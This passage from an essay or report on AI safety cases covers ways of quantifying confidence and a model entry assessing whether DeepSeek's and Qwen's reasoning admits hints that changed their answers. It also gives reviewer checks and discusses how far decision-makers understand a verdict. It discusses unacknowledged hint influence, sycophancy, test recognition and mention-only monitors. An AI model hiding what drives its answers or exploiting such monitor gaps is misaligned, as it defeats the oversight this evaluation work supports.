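The reviewers chose not to report probabilities because their estimates would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its output of little direct use.

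Working at NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) made a broader case against such numbers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found counterexamples to nine. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example on which to build a counterexample.

Half of the twelve methods used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it. In this theory, evidence divides belief between a claim, its denial and an undecided remainder. In one counterexample, the claim is that a developer has dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. With good evidence on every hazard, the method assigns the claim a belief of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replace the evidence on one hazard with a strongly unfavourable result. Belief falls only to 0.765 and the method still accepts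 the argument, although the developer has probably not dealt with that hazard. When they also merge 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knows about it, belief drops to 0.079 and the method rejects the argument.

Combining metrics can hide a conflicting result in a similar way. Suppose three metrics each assign a belief of 0.80 to a tool being faithful and 0.10 to its being unfaithful, and leave 0.10 undecided. A fourth assigns 0.05 to faithful and 0.90 to unfaithful, and leaves 0.05 undecided. Dempster's rule, the theory's original way of combining independent sources, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Adding the fourth metric to the other three makes the rule discard 89% of the combined belief as contradictory, yet the final belief that the tool is faithful is 0.91. A reviewer who saw only that number would not know that the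 metrics had conflicted.

Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different analysts would get similar numbers and that low confidence goes with more accidents, but they found no strong evidence for either. They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend a smaller role for numbers. Their framework, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the number and seriousness of the potential defeaters the developer has considered and dealt with. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) allows a calculation only after assessors have found the argument logically sound and resolved its defeaters. The case with 21 hazards would never reach the calculation, because nobody could accept the claim about the failed hazard as true. Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster-Shafer methods for trying to judge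 soundness, objections and strength all at once.

Their formulas depend on how the claims in a step relate to one another. With confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three claims, the overall figure could be any of these:

| Relation between the three claims | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and their doubts may add up | At least 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.61 |
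| Each supports the same conclusion, with complete overlap | 0.90 |
| Each supports the same conclusion, independently | 0.997 |

The first two rows suit the separate premises of an argument, and the last two suit several metrics that test one premise. So a developer who doesn't know how much the metrics overlap can't say whether the remaining doubt is 10% or 0.3%. An argument with many premises also needs high confidence in each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that a seven-part fragment of a cyberattack case needed 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall.

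Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the masking problem is persuasive, though it leaves people to judge whether an unfavourable result is bad enough to stop the case. Their answer to another counterexample is weaker. Averaging confidences of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that each smaller claim would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. This is true of a test campaign divided into ten parts, but ten near-copies of a metric can each run on the full set of prompts without losing evidence, so the developer has to merge them before averaging.

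Adding evidence can also lower the confidence figure in Bloomfield and Rushby's method. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about software, and static analysis (automated inspection of the code) gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are different enough, which gives 89.5%. This is less than testing alone gave, so the developer could raise the figure by deleting the static analysis.

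The two sides differ less than they seem to on how to handle a dissenting metric. Graydon and Holloway's examples are a warning never to use a calculated total to decide whether to investigate a bad result. Assurance 2.0 turns this warning into a procedure in which the dissent enters the safety case as a defeater and must be resolved before anyone calculates a total. The developer may refute it by showing that the metric fails on cases with known answers. If the metric is right, the developer has to narrow the claim or change the tool. The remaining option is to accept the dissent as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the combined risk from similar doubts is small, so ten minor warnings of one kind might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

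### The parts of an entry

An entry in the safety case should begin with the claim and its scope, worded so that some possible result would prove the claim false. The specification comes next, with a justification for each part. Shanklin and colleagues would base these justifications on the explanation's purpose, the institution's rules and the values at stake. Where those considerations don't settle a choice, the writer should say so in the entry.

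The entry should then name every metric the developer ran and give a reason for admitting or rejecting each. Wide use is a poor reason to admit a metric, but having detected the planted dependence in a specially trained copy of the model is a good one. Next, the entry should state the combining rule and threshold, with the date the developer fixed them, followed by all the raw results.

The developer should also report how the verdict changes under other defensible rules. If the verdict stays the same under all of them, the reviewer need not worry about the choice of rule. Any metric that disagrees with the verdict becomes a defeater, including one that favours a tool the developer rejected.

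Finally, the entry needs conditions for reopening it. DeepMind's case covers "immediate successors" of the model for four months, but the DeepMind reviewers objected that it did not tie this limit to measurable criteria. They suggest triggers such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. A verdict on faithfulness needs a few more, such as a new version of the interpretability tool or the discovery that an admitted metric misses a known kind of failure.

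### A model entry

Suppose a developer wants to use a model's written reasoning for debugging, to find out when a hint has influenced an answer. Mistakes would do little harm, so the developer has set a minimum of 75%. Young's data would support the following entry for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a hint changes the model's answer, its reasoning presents the hint as a reason at least 75% of the time, averaged over five types of hint |
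| Scope | Hints towards wrong answers on 498 multiple-choice questions; model versions of February and March 2026 |
| Specification | Ask with and without the hint, keep the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option, mark each yes or no, and report the share of yes |
| Metric admitted | Claude Sonnet 4, because it judges whether the hint served as a reason |
| Metrics rejected | Regex detector and pipeline, because both pass reasoning that only mentions the hint |
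| Rule | Pass if the whole 95% margin of error is above 75% |
| Results for DeepSeek, 899 cases | Regex 94.4%, pipeline 97.6%, Sonnet 89.9% (87.9% to 91.9%) |
| Results for Qwen, 1,308 cases | Regex 97.5%, pipeline 98.9%, Sonnet 68.3% (65.8% to 70.8%) |
| Range across rules | DeepSeek ranks first or second of twelve models; Qwen ranks anywhere from first to seventh |
| Defeater: two classifiers put Qwen first | Refuted, because they test a weaker claim |
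| Defeater: nobody has checked Sonnet against human labels | Accepted as a residual doubt for debugging only |
| Verdict | DeepSeek passes; Qwen fails |
| Reopen if | Either model changes, human labels contradict Sonnet, or the use goes beyond the scope |

The remaining doubt about Sonnet's labels is tolerable for DeepSeek because DeepSeek's pass rate is well above 75%. Sonnet passed about 808 of the 899 cases, and 75% would be 674, so Sonnet must have wrongly passed at least 134 cases for the true rate to be below 75%. The margin of error is probably too narrow because up to five cases come from the same question, but it would grow only to about 4.4 points either way even if all the cases from a question always got the same label.

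The developer can claim that DeepSeek scores above 75% for faithfulness under all three classifiers, and that its reasoning is more faithful than Qwen's under Sonnet's stricter standard. The practical gap is larger than the difference in rates because Qwen also followed more hints. On the same 2,490 hinted prompts, by Sonnet's count, a hint changed DeepSeek's answer without proper acknowledgement about 91 times and Qwen's about 415 times.

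The developer cannot claim that DeepSeek's reasoning would reveal when it defers to a user, because all 91 failures could have involved sycophancy hints. If DeepSeek followed about 170 of those hints, the average number, its faithfulness rate on them could be as low as 46%. The entry also doesn't support using the reasoning to catch hidden motives, which would require a much higher threshold and a validated judge.

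The developer can claim that Qwen's reasoning mentions the hint in at least 97% of cases, which could be enough for a monitor that only looks for mentions. The developer cannot call Qwen the most faithful of the twelve models based on two classifiers, because one contains the other. A critic cannot claim that Qwen usually hides its hints, because at least 380 of the roughly 415 cases that Sonnet marked as failures contain a phrase that the regex detector recognises.

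### A reviewer's checks

To avoid groupthink, the DeepMind reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them. They also advise reviewers to form their own view of a case's weakest parts before reading the developer's view. With closer contact with the developer, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending months filling the gaps themselves. The checks below therefore start with those that need only the documents.

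| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Describe a result that would make the claim false, then find a metric that could produce it | The metrics test a different claim |
| Compare the versions and settings in the results with those in the planned deployment | The evidence is about another model or tool |
| Compare the date of the rule with the date of the first run | The developer chose the rule after seeing the results |
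| Compare the list of metrics with an automatic log of runs | The developer left out unfavourable results |
| Recalculate the verdict without each metric in turn | One metric, or a pair of near-copies, decides the verdict |
| Recalculate it under other defensible rules | The verdict depends on the choice of rule |
| Look up the results for the kind of case the claim covers | A good average hides a bad subgroup |
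| Read a sample of cases on which the metrics disagree | The metrics define faithfulness differently, or one keeps making the same mistake |
| Run the tool on a network with random weights | The tool scores well on a model that has learnt nothing |
| Run the metrics on a model with a planted dependence | The metrics miss the failure that matters |
| Compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use | The model recognises the test |

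Reading the disagreements takes little time, but reviewers can easily skip it because the statistics look more rigorous. If a reviewer read 30 randomly chosen disagreements between the pipeline and Sonnet in Young's data, about ten would be sycophancy cases that only the pipeline passes. That would be enough for the reviewer to notice that the classifiers treat a passing mention differently.

Some checks require access that a developer may refuse for security or commercial reasons. The entry should then state that the evidence exists and what it supports, and the developer should show the evidence to a trusted reviewer under controlled conditions. If nobody outside the company can see the evidence, the reviewer should treat the step as unsupported.

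### Whether the decision-maker understands the verdict

A case can pass all these checks and still go to an executive who doesn't know what the verdict means. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. They think this is becoming less true because developers work under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent.

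One of two proposed additions to the safety case, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It identifies simplifications that are false but accurate enough for the purpose. It also includes prompts for finding suppressed dissent, such as whether the case omits awkward facts or plays down expert disagreement. These prompts apply directly when a developer has averaged a conflicting metric into a favorable overall score.

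The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which must show that they can explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence weakened, and challenge it. They may rely on someone else's understanding, but must say why they trust that person. A register lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. By this standard, an executive would need to know that the tool failed the infidelity metric, why the developer approved the tool anyway, and what would happen if the metric's result was correct, but would not need to know how to calculate infidelity.

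A team of four tried the method for twelve weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. They found serious problems with relying on DeepMind's safety case, and scaled the decision back from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. This result is useful, but a good conventional review might have led to it too. The team also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish someone who understands the case from someone who has memorised good answers. An AI could draft the personal statement, so the proposed test of defending the case without automated help may matter more than the statement itself.

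### One verdict or a profile

A profile lists the result of every metric without combining them. It preserves more of the disagreement than the range that Young recommends.

The main argument against reporting only a profile of the results is that people will combine them anyway to decide on release. If the safety case contains no combined verdict, each board member will form one privately, using unrecorded weights that reviewers can't check. A profile also lets the developer avoid ever failing, because it nearly always includes a favourable result to quote. A verdict with a threshold fixed in advance is valuable largely because it can go against the developer.

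The best argument for a profile is that different readers need different things from the results. The imaginary robotics company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, while DeepMind's case concerned severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. The company could learn almost nothing from a pass at DeepMind's level, but with the underlying results it could at least have begun an argument for its own limit. Similarly, if the model entry gave only "fail" for Qwen, it would put off a developer who only needs a monitor to find mentions of a hint. People also tend to drop a verdict's conditions as they repeat it, so "passed for debugging on multiple-choice questions" becomes "passed".

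The argument for a verdict is stronger for a particular release decision, because the claim is already fixed and someone has to be accountable for the answer. A company that supplies a model or tool to others usually can't know what claims they will make, so it should publish the profile and leave the verdict to them. The developer making the release decision also needs the profile, but an entry with all the raw results already contains it. The summary for the board should state the claim and the verdict in the same sentence, followed by the most serious defeater that the developer has accepted rather than refuted. In the model entry, the summary would read, "DeepSeek's reasoning passes for debugging, but nobody has checked the judge against human labels."
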